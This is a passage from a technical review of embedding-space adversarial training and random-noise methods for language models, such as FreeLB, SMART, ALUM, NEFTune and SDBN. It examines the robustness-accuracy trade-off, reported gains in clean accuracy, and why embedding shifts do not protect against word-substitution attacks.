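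Zhang and colleagues construct a case in which robustness and accuracy conflict. The input is a number between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates between negative and positive in strips of width ε. A perfect classifier has no clean error, but every input lies within ε of a strip's edge, so the classifier's boundary error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" is more robust because it has no boundary error, but its clean error is 50%.

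In this example the attacker moves the input into a strip where the other label is correct. A classifier is right to change its answer there, so counting the change as a failure makes robustness conflict with accuracy by definition. An invisible change to a photograph of a dog, by contrast, does not change the correct label.

Zhang and colleagues propose a training method, TRADES, that applies smoothness regularisation to images, as SMART and ALUM later did to embeddings. The weight of the penalty sets the balance between the two errors. In the strip example, a very small weight leads to the perfect classifier and a very large one to the constant answer.

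### Limited data as the cause

Raghunathan and colleagues argue that a classifier can have both high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy on ordinary photographs, but that training fails to find one for lack of data. Their adversarially trained network classified every CIFAR-10 training image correctly, with and without an attack, so it could represent a robust solution. The loss of accuracy appeared only on new images.

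They illustrate this with a staircase-shaped function. Most inputs are whole numbers, and the correct output is the input rounded to the nearest whole number. The attacker can move an input slightly to either side without changing the correct output. Ordinary training on a few examples finds a straight line, which is almost right everywhere. Robust training has to fit a flat step around each example, and with 40 examples the resulting curve predicts poorly between them. With 25,000 examples, the training set covers every step, and the robust model becomes more accurate than the ordinary one. If the true function is flat, robust training helps at every sample size, because the robust solution is also the simple one.

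*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) shows that even extra training examples with correct labels can increase a model's error on new data. In a simple case, a linear model's first two weights should be 1 and 0, but the training data contain no information about either. A training method that favours small weights sets both to 0. If we then add an example in which both features equal 1 and the output is 1, the smallest weights that fit it are 0.5 and 0.5. This moves the first weight closer to its correct value but the second further away. The error on new data rises if the second feature has more than three times the variance of the first.

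On CIFAR-10, the gap in clean accuracy shrank as the training set grew. The 2020 paper also tests robust self-training, in which an ordinary model labels extra images that are then added to the original ones for adversarial training. The table splits the reported errors as Zhang and colleagues suggest. The last two rows use 500,000 extra images.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean error | Boundary error | Robust error |
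|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.8% | 94.4% | 99.2% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 12.7% | 41.5% | 54.2% |
| TRADES | 16.0% | 28.6% | 44.6% |
| PGD with self-training | 8.2% | 33.3% | 41.5% |
| TRADES with self-training | 10.3% | 26.6% | 36.9% |

In the first three rows, boundary error falls as clean error rises. Self-training lowers both errors for each method, which a strict trade-off would not allow. Clean error is still above the 3.6% of an ordinary model trained on the same extra images. Limited data therefore explains much of the loss of accuracy, but these results do not show that it explains all of it.

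In image experiments, Tsipras and colleagues found instead that adversarial training raised clean accuracy when training examples were few, most clearly on the handwritten digits of MNIST, and lowered it when they were plentiful. Raghunathan and colleagues saw no such loss on MNIST and attribute the difference to how the two groups initialised their networks.

*The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (Min, Chen and Karbasi, 2020) shows that more training data can lower or raise a robust classifier's test loss, depending on the perturbation radius ε. In the simplest version of the model, a single feature has a mean of μ times the label, and the robust classifier uses the feature only if its average in the training data exceeds ε. When ε is well below μ, more data makes the classifier more likely to use the feature, and the test loss falls. When ε is above μ, more data makes the classifier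 more likely to discard the feature, so the test loss eventually rises. When ε is slightly below μ, the loss falls, rises and falls again as data accumulate. In a simulation with μ = 1, more data lowered the test loss at ε = 0.5.

### Small shifts in a pre-trained model

For text, the main question is whether the embedding shifts are large enough to erase useful features. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) studied the same question for images by measuring the distance between the closest pictures of different classes. On CIFAR-10 this distance is 0.21, about seven times the usual attack radius of 0.031. They prove that if classes lie at least two radii apart, some classifier has perfect clean and robust accuracy. They conclude that the trade-off is "not intrinsic" and attribute it to current training methods, which generalise poorly. On house-number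 photographs, adding dropout to adversarial training raised clean accuracy from 91.7% to 93.1% and robust accuracy from 54.2% to 57.9%.

The distance measurement is weaker evidence than it seems because it covers only a finite sample, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. A sample from the task of Tsipras and colleagues would pass the same test, even though the theorem rules out a classifier that is both accurate and robust on that task. With the values used above and 10,000 examples of each label, even the closest pair with different labels would typically differ by more than 4 in some feature, far more than the radius of 0.06.

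For embeddings the argument is stronger, because every clean input consists of rows from a known, finite table. If the attacker can move each token's embedding by less than half the distance to the nearest other row, a program could replace each shifted embedding with the closest row, recover the original text exactly and pass it to an ordinary classifier. This system's robust accuracy would equal its clean accuracy on any task. SMART's radius of 0.00001 per coordinate moves a 768-number embedding by at most 0.0003, so the condition holds unless two rows are almost identical. At such a radius, the premise that the attacker can erase useful features is false. For larger radii, such as FreeLB's, one would have to measure the distances between rows to know whether the condition holds.

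Training may not find such a classifier, so the argument from limited data still applies. RTE has only 2,500 training examples, far fewer than CIFAR-10, but fine-tuning starts from a model already trained on billions of words. Liu and colleagues suggest that adversarial pre-training may resolve the conflict because, like robust self-training, it uses unlabelled data. The comparison is loose, since self-training produces labels for the task and pre-training does not. Adversarial pre-training also cannot be the whole explanation, because FreeLB improves accuracy while using adversarial training only during fine-tuning.

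Liu and colleagues also suggest that shifted embeddings may stay closer to realistic inputs than shifted pixels do. This is hard to reconcile with the fact that a shifted embedding usually corresponds to no word. They leave the theoretical analysis of both ideas to future work.

### A regression with one weight

Even when the shifts erase nothing, they change what the model learns. The one-weight model of Altinisik and colleagues, which predicts y as θ × x, shows by how much. With a fixed shift δ and a single training example, the best slopes θ under three losses are:

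- ordinary least squares: θ = xy / x²
- clean loss plus loss on the shifted input: θ = (2xy + yδ) / (x² + (x + δ)²)
- clean loss plus smoothness penalty: θ = xy / (x² + δ²)

With x = 1, y = 0.5 and δ = 0.2, ordinary least squares gives a slope of 0.5, which fits the example exactly. Training on the shifted input as well gives 1.1/2.44, or 0.451, because the line now has to come close to 0.5 at both x = 1 and x = 1.2. Smoothness regularisation gives 0.5/1.04, or 0.481.

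The smoothness result is the same shrinkage as in ridge regression, since the total loss is (θ − 0.5)² + 0.04θ². Doubling the shift would lower the slope further, to 0.431.

Altinisik and colleagues expect training on the true label to stay closer to least squares than smoothness regularisation does, because δ appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the true-label solution. The opposite happens with this single example. Adding the mirror-image example, x = −1 and y = −0.5, cancels the δ terms in the numerator. Training on the true label then gives a slope of 0.490, while smoothness regularisation still gives 0.481. Their expectation holds for data balanced around zero but not in general.

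They also trained a single neuron 25 times on noisy data with a true slope of 0.5. The estimates varied less between runs with true-label training, which they interpret as greater robustness. However, this spread measures how stable the estimate is when training is repeated, not how well a model withstands shifted inputs.

With a fixed shift, the attacker can't respond to the model. At a slope of 0.451, the prediction for x = 1 is too low, so the most harmful shift is now −0.2, which lowers it further. A new search would find that shift, and training on it would push the slope back up. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) gives the exact worst-case loss, which for one weight is (|y − θx| + ε|θ|)². The last column below uses this loss instead of the fixed shift.

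| Loss | Fixed shift of +0.2 | Fixed shift of −0.2 | Worst shift up to 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Clean + shifted input | 0.451 | 0.549 | 0.500 |
| Clean + smoothness | 0.481 | 0.481 | 0.481 |

The drop to 0.451 is therefore an artefact of the fixed shift, while the shrinkage to 0.481 is real. If training uses only the worst-case loss on shifted inputs, the slope stays at 0.5 for every radius below the input size of 1 and falls to zero for every radius above it. As in the classification examples, the outcome depends on how the radius compares with the signal.

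Ribeiro and colleagues prove that when a linear model has more weights than training examples, adversarial training with a perturbation radius below a threshold can still fit the training data exactly, and it finds the smallest weights that do so. When there are more examples than weights, it can act like ridge regression. A fine-tuned BERT has far more weights than training examples, but it is not linear, so these results are only a rough guide to its behaviour.

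Shrinkage can also improve accuracy. If noise had raised the label in the example from a true value of 0.48 to 0.5, the slope of 0.481 would predict new data better than the exact fit.

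## Why small perturbations can raise accuracy on ordinary text

Since 2016, researchers have reported that embedding-space adversarial training raises accuracy on unperturbed text in many language tasks, usually by about one percentage point. Most of the evidence comes from older models (recurrent networks, BERT and RoBERTa). The gain clearly exceeds the variation between training runs on only some tasks, and researchers disagree about what causes it.

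### Recurrent networks in 2016

Miyato and colleagues trained an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text one word at a time, first to predict the next word and then to classify texts. They tuned the dropout rate for every method, and also the perturbation radius for the adversarial ones. The table gives error rates on unaltered test text.

| Dataset | Labelled examples | Ordinary training | Adversarial, true label | Smoothness regularisation |
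|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 25,000 | 7.39% | 6.21% | 5.91% |
| Elec (product reviews) | 24,792 | 6.24% | 5.61% | 5.54% |
| RCV1 (news topics) | 15,564 | 7.40% | 7.12% | 7.05% |
| Rotten Tomatoes (review snippets) | 9,596 | 17.9% | 16.8% | 19.1% |
| DBpedia (Wikipedia topics) | 560,000 | 0.90% | 0.79% | 0.76% |

IMDB has 25,000 test reviews, so the sampling error of an error rate near 7% is about 0.16 percentage points. Adversarial training on the true label lowered the error rate by 1.2 points, which is far more than the sampling error. Smoothness regularisation had the extra advantage of using unlabelled text on every dataset except DBpedia.

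The unlabelled text reduced accuracy on Rotten Tomatoes. Each training step combined 64 labelled snippets with 512 sentences for the smoothness penalty. Miyato and colleagues suspect that the penalty outweighed the loss on the labelled snippets, so the model learned to make stable predictions at the expense of accuracy. Combining the two adversarial losses reduced the error to 16.6%.

### FreeLB on GLUE

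Zhu and colleagues applied FreeLB only during fine-tuning, and BERT-base's overall GLUE test score rose from 78.3 to 79.4. The largest gains were on two tasks with small training sets, RTE (66.4 to 70.1) and CoLA (52.1 to 54.5). MNLI, which has 393,000 training examples, also improved, by 1.1 points on genres seen in training and 1.2 on new ones. Accuracy fell by 1.3 points on MRPC, whose training set is almost as small as RTE's. The baseline scores come from the original BERT paper, so small differences in fine-tuning could account for part of these changes.

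On the same test, an ensemble of seven FreeLB models per task raised RoBERTa-large's score from 88.5 to 88.8. The development-set comparison is a better guide to the effect of FreeLB itself. For that comparison, Zhu and colleagues trained single RoBERTa-large models with five random seeds. The table shows medians, with standard deviations in brackets, for the five tasks on which they also reran ordinary fine-tuning. CoLA and STS-B scores are correlations multiplied by 100.

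| Task | Ordinary fine-tuning | FreeLB | Gain | Gain ÷ ordinary standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 85.6 (1.7) | 88.1 (1.2) | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| MRPC | 90.7 (0.5) | 91.4 (0.7) | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| STS-B | 92.2 (0.2) | 92.7 (0.1) | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| CoLA | 67.6 (1.3) | 71.1 (0.9) | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| SST-2 | 96.6 (0.3) | 96.8 (0.2) | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The gains on CoLA and STS-B are larger than the spread between seeds, but the gain on SST-2 is smaller. The 2.5-point gain on RTE amounts to only seven sentence pairs, because the development set has 277. Zhu and colleagues also picked the best radius, step size and number of steps for each task, which gave FreeLB more chances than ordinary fine-tuning to score well.

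On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, FreeLB raised RoBERTa-large's development-set accuracy from 77.6% to 78.8%, but earlier researchers had already reported 78.4% without FreeLB. The gain was smaller on the test set, where a single FreeLB model scored 72.2%, against a reported 72.1% for ordinary RoBERTa.

### Adversarial pre-training

ALUM applies smoothness regularisation during pre-training. Adversarial steps take longer than ordinary ones, so Liu and colleagues compared ALUM with a BERT model given ordinary pre-training for about the same total time. They then fine-tuned all the models without perturbations. SQuAD is a set of reading-comprehension questions, scored here by F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer.

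| Pre-training | SQuAD 1.1 | SQuAD 2.0 | MNLI, familiar genres | MNLI, new genres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million ordinary steps | 88.5 | 76.5 | 84.5% | 84.4% |
| 1.6 million ordinary steps | 89.6 | 77.8 | 85.0% | 84.8% |
| 500,000 ordinary, then 500,000 adversarial | 90.8 | 80.2 | 85.8% | 86.1% |

Longer training explains between a quarter and a half of ALUM's advantage over the model trained for less time. ALUM still scores 0.8 to 2.4 points higher than the model trained for the same time. On MNLI, this gain is larger for genres absent from the training data (1.3 points) than for genres in it (0.8), so ALUM improved out-of-distribution accuracy at least as much as clean accuracy.

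Liu and colleagues also continued pre-training RoBERTa-large for 100,000 steps. Ordinary training changed its MNLI and SST-2 scores by no more than 0.1 points, while ALUM raised MNLI by 0.7 and SST-2 by 0.2. Across eight GLUE tasks, the changes with ALUM ranged from −0.3 on STS-B to +0.7 on RTE and MNLI. On two other entailment tasks, adding adversarial fine-tuning with SMART raised test accuracy from 93.0% to 93.4% (SNLI) and from 96.3% to 96.8% (SciTail).

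### Tasks on which the gain disappears

In *Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested BERT-base on seven tasks, running each setting five times. Two of the tasks come from GLUE, which consists mostly of short classification problems. Of the other five, WNUT involves finding names in social media posts, DREAM and RACE test comprehension, and HellaSwag and AlphaNLI test common sense. The last column shows results for their own method, CreAT, which looks for perturbations that also change the output of the model's final layer.

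| Task | Ordinary | FreeLB | SMART | PGD | CreAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.3 | 85.5 | 85.6 | 85.2 | 85.3 |
| QQP | 71.6 | 73.1 | 72.7 | 72.9 | 73.0 |
| WNUT | 48.6 | 48.2 | 48.8 | 49.7 | 49.9 |
| DREAM | 63.0 | 64.1 | 64.5 | 63.8 | 66.0 |
| HellaSwag | 39.4 | 39.8 | 39.2 | 36.0 | 40.5 |
| AlphaNLI | 65.2 | 65.3 | 65.1 | 64.9 | 67.0 |
| RACE | 65.3 | 62.8 | 63.3 | 63.0 | 68.0 |

The gains on MNLI and QQP closely match those that Zhu and colleagues found, so a weak baseline is less likely to explain them. On the other five tasks, the older methods had almost no effect on average, and all three lowered accuracy on RACE by at least two points. Wu and colleagues report an average gain of 0.1 for FreeLB on these five tasks, but the scores they list average 56.0, compared with 56.3 for ordinary fine-tuning.

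Accuracy also depends on the step size. On HellaSwag, FreeLB scored 39.8 with a step size of 0.001 and 36.6 with 0.1, a difference larger than most of the gains in the table.

Wu and colleagues also tested adversarial pre-training, continuing BERT's pre-training for the same number of steps with each method. Compared with ordinary pre-training, FreeLB barely changed scores on HellaSwag and two paraphrase tasks, and PGD raised them by 0.5 to 0.8 points. Unlike in the ALUM comparison, the ordinary model got no extra steps to make up for PGD's longer running time.

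### Worst-case shifts and random noise

A small random shift of the embeddings changes the loss much less than a worst-case shift of the same length, so it may not improve accuracy enough to replace the compute-intensive search for the worst case. A random direction is almost at right angles to the gradient, with a typical cosine of about 0.036 in 768 dimensions. Noise would therefore have to be about 28 times as long as a worst-case shift to change the loss as much, and half the time it would lower the loss. For a 20-token sentence, whose embeddings contain 15,360 numbers, the typical cosine is 0.008 and the noise would have to be 124 times as long.

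Over many draws of random noise, the rises and falls in loss along the gradient cancel, leaving an average change of about ½ε² times the curvature of the loss averaged over all directions, where ε is the length of the noise. Training on noise therefore smooths the loss a little in every direction, while a worst-case search concentrates on the direction in which the loss or the output changes most.

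In the recurrent-network experiments by Miyato and colleagues, random shifts to the word embeddings reduced error, but by less than adversarial shifts did. On IMDB, the error was 7.39% with no shifts, 7.20% with random shifts on the labelled reviews, and 6.21% with adversarial shifts on the same reviews. Applying random shifts to the unlabelled reviews as well lowered the error to 6.78%, giving about 40% of the improvement from smoothness regularisation. On DBpedia, random shifts gave an error of 0.85%, roughly midway between the errors from ordinary and adversarial training.

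Whether PGD improves on random shifts with BERT depends on the task. In three runs per setting, Wu and colleagues found that random shifts gave 84.1% accuracy on MNLI, slightly below ordinary fine-tuning at 84.3%, while PGD gave 85.2%. On DREAM, random shifts gave 63.6% and PGD 64.0%, a difference well within the spread between runs. On AlphaNLI, both gave 64.9%, slightly less than training without shifts.

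### NEFTune

The best-known result for random noise comes from *NEFTune* (Jain, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). *NEFTune* added noise to the embeddings during instruction tuning, the stage at which a language model learns to follow instructions from example answers. It drew each coordinate of the noise uniformly from −1 to 1 and multiplied it by α/√(Ld), where L is the number of tokens, d is the number of coordinates per token and α sets the noise level. The shift across all tokens then has a length of about α/√3, or 2.9 when α is 5.

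*NEFTune: Noisy Embeddings Improve Instruction Finetuning* measured quality with AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of an older OpenAI model. GPT-4 preferred the answers of LLaMA-2-7B, a language model from Meta, 29.8% of the time after ordinary tuning on the Alpaca dataset and 64.7% of the time when noise was added to the word embeddings during tuning. On three other datasets, the gain was 8 to 9 percentage points. Scores on four multiple-choice benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed, so the noise affected the model's writing more than its knowledge.

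It also made the answers much longer. After tuning on Alpaca, the average answer grew from 375 to 1,062 characters, and AlpacaEval tends to favour long answers. Jain and colleagues checked this with an earlier model, LLaMA-1:

| Model tuned on Alpaca | Preferred by GPT-4 | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tuning | 32.4% | 375 |
| Ordinary, forced to continue for 250 tokens | 38.6% | 1,111 |
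| Ordinary, prompted for a long and comprehensive answer | 48.0% | 621 |
| NEFTune | 62.0% | 1,058 |

They conclude that length alone cannot explain the gain. But a simple prompt recovered about half of it while adding only a third as much text, and forcing a model to continue after it has finished its answer differs from having it write a longer answer. The controls therefore don't show how much of the remaining gain comes from a fuller style of writing.

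The size of the gain also depends on the judge. When ChatGPT instead of GPT-4 judged the LLaMA-2 answers, the gain on Alpaca fell from 35 points to 14. In a small blind comparison, the researchers preferred the NEFTune answer in 88 of 140 cases and the ordinary one in 30, with 22 ties. Without the ties, they preferred NEFTune 75% of the time, whereas GPT-4 preferred it on the same pairs 93% of the time. Jain and colleagues chose α from three values by its AlpacaEval score. They used the same random seed for every run, so the results do not show how much the gain would change with another seed.

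In the same work, random noise did better than worst-case shifts. On one dataset, with ChatGPT as judge, LLaMA-1 scored 62.3% with ordinary tuning, 63.5% with a tuned version of FreeLB, which uses worst-case shifts, and 67.5% with NEFTune, which uses random noise. These scores measure preference for one answer over another rather than correct labels, so they don't necessarily contradict the IMDB and MNLI results.

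*Beyond Fine-tuning* (2024), which adapts language models to clinical text, tested NEFTune in place of ordinary instruction tuning and found that α = 5 worked best of several noise levels. Its printed formula puts α under the square root, which would make the noise at α = 5 less than half as large as in the original method, so α values from the two papers may not be comparable.

### Training a small share of the weights

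The largest recent gain in clean accuracy comes from models in which most weights stay fixed. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning saves memory by training only a small number of weights for each task. The most common form is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves a weight matrix W₀ as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + AB

If W₀ is a 768 × 768 matrix, it contains 589,824 weights. With a rank of 12, A is 768 × 12 and B is 12 × 768, so training adjusts only 18,432 numbers, 3.1% as many. A lower rank means fewer trainable weights but also restricts how the matrix can change.

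In *Small Data, Big Noise*, Cohen, Simai and Shaham (2026) combined LoRA with embedding-space adversarial training. Their method, SDBN, moves every coordinate of the embeddings by 0.0001 in the direction that raises the loss, then updates the weights using only the loss on the shifted embeddings. Training starts with three ordinary epochs (passes through the data), followed by 10 to 20 with shifts. The baseline runs use the same schedule without shifts.

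The main test of SDBN used Banking77, a collection of bank customers' questions sorted into 77 kinds of request. On a small subset, SDBN raised the clean accuracy of DeBERTa-v3, a later relative of BERT, by 23.6 points with LoRA but by only 1.3 points with full fine-tuning. Accuracy also rose with two other parameter-efficient methods, by 16.0 points with BitFit, which trains only the constants added within each layer, and by 13.3 points with Adapter, which trains small extra layers.

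Cohen and colleagues suggest that training a small set of weights makes the adversarial signal more focused, and that full fine-tuning can overfit the perturbed examples. Alternatively, the LoRA baseline may have been undertrained. The comparison lists only the gains, but the results for BERT-base on Banking77 also include the accuracies. Each number below is a mean over five seeds.

| Share of training data | LoRA | LoRA with SDBN | Gain | Adapter without SDBN |
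|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 91.6% | 91.8% | 0.2 | 92.8% |
| 50% | 89.1% | 89.9% | 0.9 | 90.6% |
| 20% | 82.5% | 84.8% | 2.3 | 86.2% |
| 10% | 66.4% | 72.9% | 6.4 | 78.3% |
| 5% | 36.3% | 43.3% | 7.0 | 58.7% |

The gain grows as the data shrink, but even with 5% of the data it is less than a third of the 23.6 points reported for DeBERTa-v3. Ordinary Adapter training also beats LoRA with SDBN at every size. At 5%, it is 22 points ahead of ordinary LoRA, although both methods start from the same pre-trained model and see the same examples. The LoRA runs therefore missed much of what could be learned from those examples.

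The training schedule may explain why. The 10% subset has 1,000 questions, which at a batch size of 32 gives 32 weight updates per epoch, or only about 400 to 700 over 13 to 23 epochs. The full dataset gives ten times as many. Cohen and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0001 throughout. If the small-data LoRA runs stopped before they converged, SDBN may have helped by speeding up learning. Training the baseline for longer, or at a higher learning rate, would show whether the gain persists.

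Other figures in the same paper also suggest the result is sensitive to the set-up. For BERT-base with LoRA, 1,000 Banking77 questions and shifted embeddings, one table gives an accuracy of 72.9% and another 57.6%. That difference is more than twice the gain from SDBN. Accuracy varied with the radius too, from 67.4% when each coordinate moved by 0.00001 to 72.9% at 0.0001, 63.0% at 0.001 and 4.4% at 0.01.

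Random noise helped LLaMA-2-7B less when only a few weights were trained, the opposite of the pattern with SDBN. Jain and colleagues tried NEFTune with QLoRA, a form of LoRA that also stores the fixed weights at lower precision. With ChatGPT as judge, this model gained at most 5 points on Alpaca, compared with 14 under full fine-tuning. The larger LLaMA-2-13B gained up to 10 points with QLoRA. Jain and colleagues suggest that the low precision or the shorter training might explain the smaller gains.

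### Weaker results on generated answers

Cohen and colleagues found SDBN less effective for models that generate text, so they developed a variant, SDBN-p, that does not perturb the embeddings. Instead, GPT-5.2 writes several altered versions of each training example, and the model trains on the version with the highest loss. The table compares methods on SQuAD, scored by exact matches with the correct answer, and on TweetQA, a set of questions about tweets, scored by F1. All the models used LoRA and 200 training examples.

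| Task and model | Ordinary | NEFTune | FreeLB | SMART | SDBN-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, LLaMA-3.2-1B | 58.9 | 59.7 | 57.0 | 52.6 | 59.8 |
| SQuAD, Qwen-2.5-7B | 58.0 | 58.1 | 53.9 | – | 72.8 |
| TweetQA, LLaMA-2-7B | 68.1 | 69.3 | 76.6 | 66.7 | 80.8 |
| TweetQA, LLaMA-3.2-1B | 65.5 | 66.9 | – | 66.6 | 67.2 |

The worst-case embedding methods lowered the score in four of the six comparisons, although FreeLB gained 8.5 points in one. SDBN-p did best in every row, but it also had help from a much stronger model, so its advantage is weak evidence about the effect of embedding shifts.

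These results are also a test of NEFTune by another group. Its gains range from 0.1 to 1.4 points, and on the two tasks with a reported spread they are similar to or smaller than the variation between seeds. With DeBERTa-v3, NEFTune left the exact-match score on SQuAD unchanged at 55.0%, while SDBN raised it to 57.8%. On BLESS, a task about how pairs of words relate, NEFTune lowered accuracy from 89.8% to 89.1%. All these tests compare answers with a fixed correct one, so a longer or more fluent reply earns no credit. Style therefore probably accounts for a considerable part of the large AlpacaEval gains.

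### Regularisation on small datasets

The simplest explanation for gains in clean accuracy is that the perturbations act as a regulariser, which should help most on small datasets. The gains on RTE and CoLA fit this, as do SDBN's larger gains on smaller subsets. Jain and colleagues found a direct sign of reduced overfitting. When trained with noise added to its embeddings, LLaMA-2 had a higher loss on its Alpaca training examples but a slightly lower loss on a different dataset. Its answers to training prompts also repeated less of the example answers' wording.

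Small training sets cannot be the whole explanation. Adversarial training removed 12% of the errors on DBpedia, which has 560,000 labelled examples, not much less than the 16% it removed on IMDB. FreeLB raised the score on MNLI, a large dataset, by more than a point, but lowered test accuracy on the much smaller MRPC. ALUM also raises accuracy when the model is fine-tuned without perturbations, so that gain must come from what the model learns in pre-training.

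### Invariance near each example

Zhu and colleagues propose that FreeLB helps by making the model's answers more stable under small changes to each example. They cite a theorem that a learning method invariant to T transformations of its input may have a generalisation error up to √T times smaller. On GLUE, FreeLB trains on at most two or three perturbations per example, so the error could be at most about 1.7 times smaller.

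To test the idea, they ran 2,000 steps of PGD around each development example and measured how much the loss rose. The table gives the median rise for three RoBERTa-large models per task, with each model's score in brackets.

| Training | RTE | CoLA | MRPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00051 (86.7) | 0.00061 (69.9) | 0.0102 (91.7) |
| PGD | 0.00047 (87.4) | 0.01282 (70.8) | 0.0057 (91.2) |
| FreeLB | 0.00030 (89.2) | 0.00014 (71.4) | 0.0036 (91.2) |

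Loss rises least with FreeLB on all three tasks, so FreeLB makes the model more stable. But the three models rank the same by stability as by accuracy only on RTE. On CoLA, the PGD model's loss rises 21 times as much as the ordinary model's, yet the PGD model scores higher. On MRPC, both adversarially trained models are more stable than the ordinary one but less accurate.

The measurement also includes only examples that all three models classify correctly, so it leaves out the examples that account for their differences in accuracy.

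### Wider margins

A related idea is that adversarial training moves the decision boundary away from the training examples. For a linear classifier with weights w, an example at distance m on the correct side of the boundary has a worst-case logistic loss of

ln(1 + e^(−‖w‖(m − ε))).

In the two-weight classifier used earlier, ‖w‖ is 5 and m is 0.2, so a radius ε of 0.1 reduces the score from 1.0 to 0.5. Ordinary training can lower the loss on any correctly classified example by enlarging the weights. When the embeddings are shifted, enlarging the weights raises the loss on examples closer to the boundary than ε, so training is more likely to move the boundary instead.

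Miyato and colleagues compare adversarial training with support vector machines, an older type of classifier that also seeks a wide margin. Their network made fewer errors on IMDB than the published support vector machines, but it also used pre-training and different features, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the margin.

Measurements by Zhu and colleagues suggest that most examples already have a comfortable margin. On RTE, the ordinary model's median loss is 0.00045 before the embeddings are shifted, and the median rise after the shift is 0.00051. At a loss of about 0.001, the model still gives the correct label a probability of 99.9%. If wider margins raise accuracy, they must do so through the minority of examples near the boundary, which these medians do not describe.

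### Better embeddings

Training with perturbations can also change the embeddings. In the ordinary IMDB model, "bad" was the third-nearest neighbour of "good". It was the 19th after adversarial training, the 21st after smoothness regularisation, and only the sixth after training with random noise. Miyato and colleagues argue that words with the same grammatical role but opposite meanings have to move apart, because otherwise a small shift in an embedding could reverse the meaning of a sentence.

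This may have helped their recurrent network, but a model can benefit from perturbations without changing its embeddings. Jain and colleagues repeated NEFTune on Alpaca with the embedding table frozen. The score, judged by ChatGPT, was 61.1%, compared with 62.6% with a trainable table and 48.3% with ordinary tuning. Most of the gain must therefore come from the later layers.

### What embedding shifts fail to change

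Wu and colleagues attribute the benefit to those later layers. They divided a BERT-type model into an encoder, which turns each token into a vector that reflects its context, and a task-specific classifier on top. During the first fifth of training, they measured how much each perturbation raised the loss and how far it rotated the encoder's output vectors.

On SST-2 and MNLI, worst-case shifts turned the vectors much further than random shifts did, and training on them raised accuracy by 1.2 and 0.9 points. On DREAM and HellaSwag, worst-case shifts still raised the loss more than random ones but turned the vectors only about as far, and training on them did not reliably improve accuracy. Wu and colleagues conclude that such shifts make the classifier err while barely disturbing the encoder, so the encoder learns little from them. Since the classifier receives only the encoder's output, the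 loss must rise through small changes to that output in directions that strongly affect the classifier.

CreAT tests this explanation by searching for shifts that both raise the loss and change the direction of the encoder's output. It raised the average score on the five harder tasks by 2.0 points, which supports the explanation, although four tasks are few for establishing a link between encoder changes and accuracy. When the search targeted only the encoder's output, accuracy rose from 63.0% to 65.0% on DREAM but fell from 84.3% to 83.5% on MNLI. Changing the encoder's output alone therefore does not raise accuracy on every task, and Wu and colleagues do not explain the drop on MNLI.

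## Resisting shifted embeddings and resisting changed words

Embedding-space adversarial training does not necessarily protect models against attackers who change words, though researchers have hoped it would do this as well as raise accuracy on unaltered text. Zhu and colleagues give the usual argument for expecting such protection. They call an attacker who shifts embeddings "strictly stronger" than one who edits text, because the embedding attacker can reach points that no text produces. A model that withstands the stronger attacker should then withstand the weaker one too. This would follow if the embedding attacker could move anywhere, but during training every shift has to stay inside the perturbation radius, and exchanging one word for another usually moves the embedding much further.

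### The distance from one word to another

Swapping one word for another shifts the input embedding by the new word's embedding minus the old one's. Adversarial training covers the swap only if that shift is within the perturbation radius.

The two-weight classifier used earlier gives the embedding (0.2, 0.1) a score of 1.0. Within an L2 radius of 0.1, an attacker can lower the score only to 0.5, so no allowed shift flips the label. A synonym with the embedding (0, −0.1) would score −0.4, so swapping it in would flip the label. The classifier's robustness within the radius doesn't prevent this because the synonym is 0.28 away.

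*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports the distance from each embedding to its nearest neighbour in BERT-tiny, a much smaller version of BERT with 30,522 vocabulary entries. Distance here is the largest difference in any one coordinate. The median is 0.106, and 80% of entries fall between 0.072 and 0.134. The closest pair is 0.030 apart.

SMART and ALUM move each coordinate by at most 0.00001, which is 1/3,000 of the gap between that closest pair. Altinisik and colleagues limit the L2 length of the shift to 0.003, a tenth of the smallest gap. They also describe clipping at ±0.003, which might apply to each coordinate separately. That would allow a longer shift, but still one too short to reach another word. FreeLB's radii of 0.15 to 0.6 are harder to compare with the gaps between words. BERT-tiny's embeddings have 128 coordinates, so a neighbour at the median distance could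 be anywhere from 0.106 to 1.2 away in L2 length. FreeLB might therefore reach some neighbours, but its radius limits the combined shift of all the words in the text, so moving one word that far would leave little for the others.

These distances come from one small model, and those in larger models may differ. They are also lower bounds on the shift an attacker needs, since a word's nearest neighbour is often not a usable synonym. Attackers also usually change several words. TextFooler changed about 6% of the words in IMDB reviews, or about 14 in an average review. If each swap moves a word's embedding the same distance, changing 14 words shifts the whole input √14, or about 3.7, times as far as changing one.

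At a small radius, a model can be perfectly robust to shifted embeddings without being any more robust to changed words. In BERT-tiny, replacing each shifted embedding with the nearest row of the embedding table undoes any shift that moves every coordinate by less than 0.015, which is half the smallest gap between rows. This doesn't help against a changed word, because the new word's embedding is already a row in the table.

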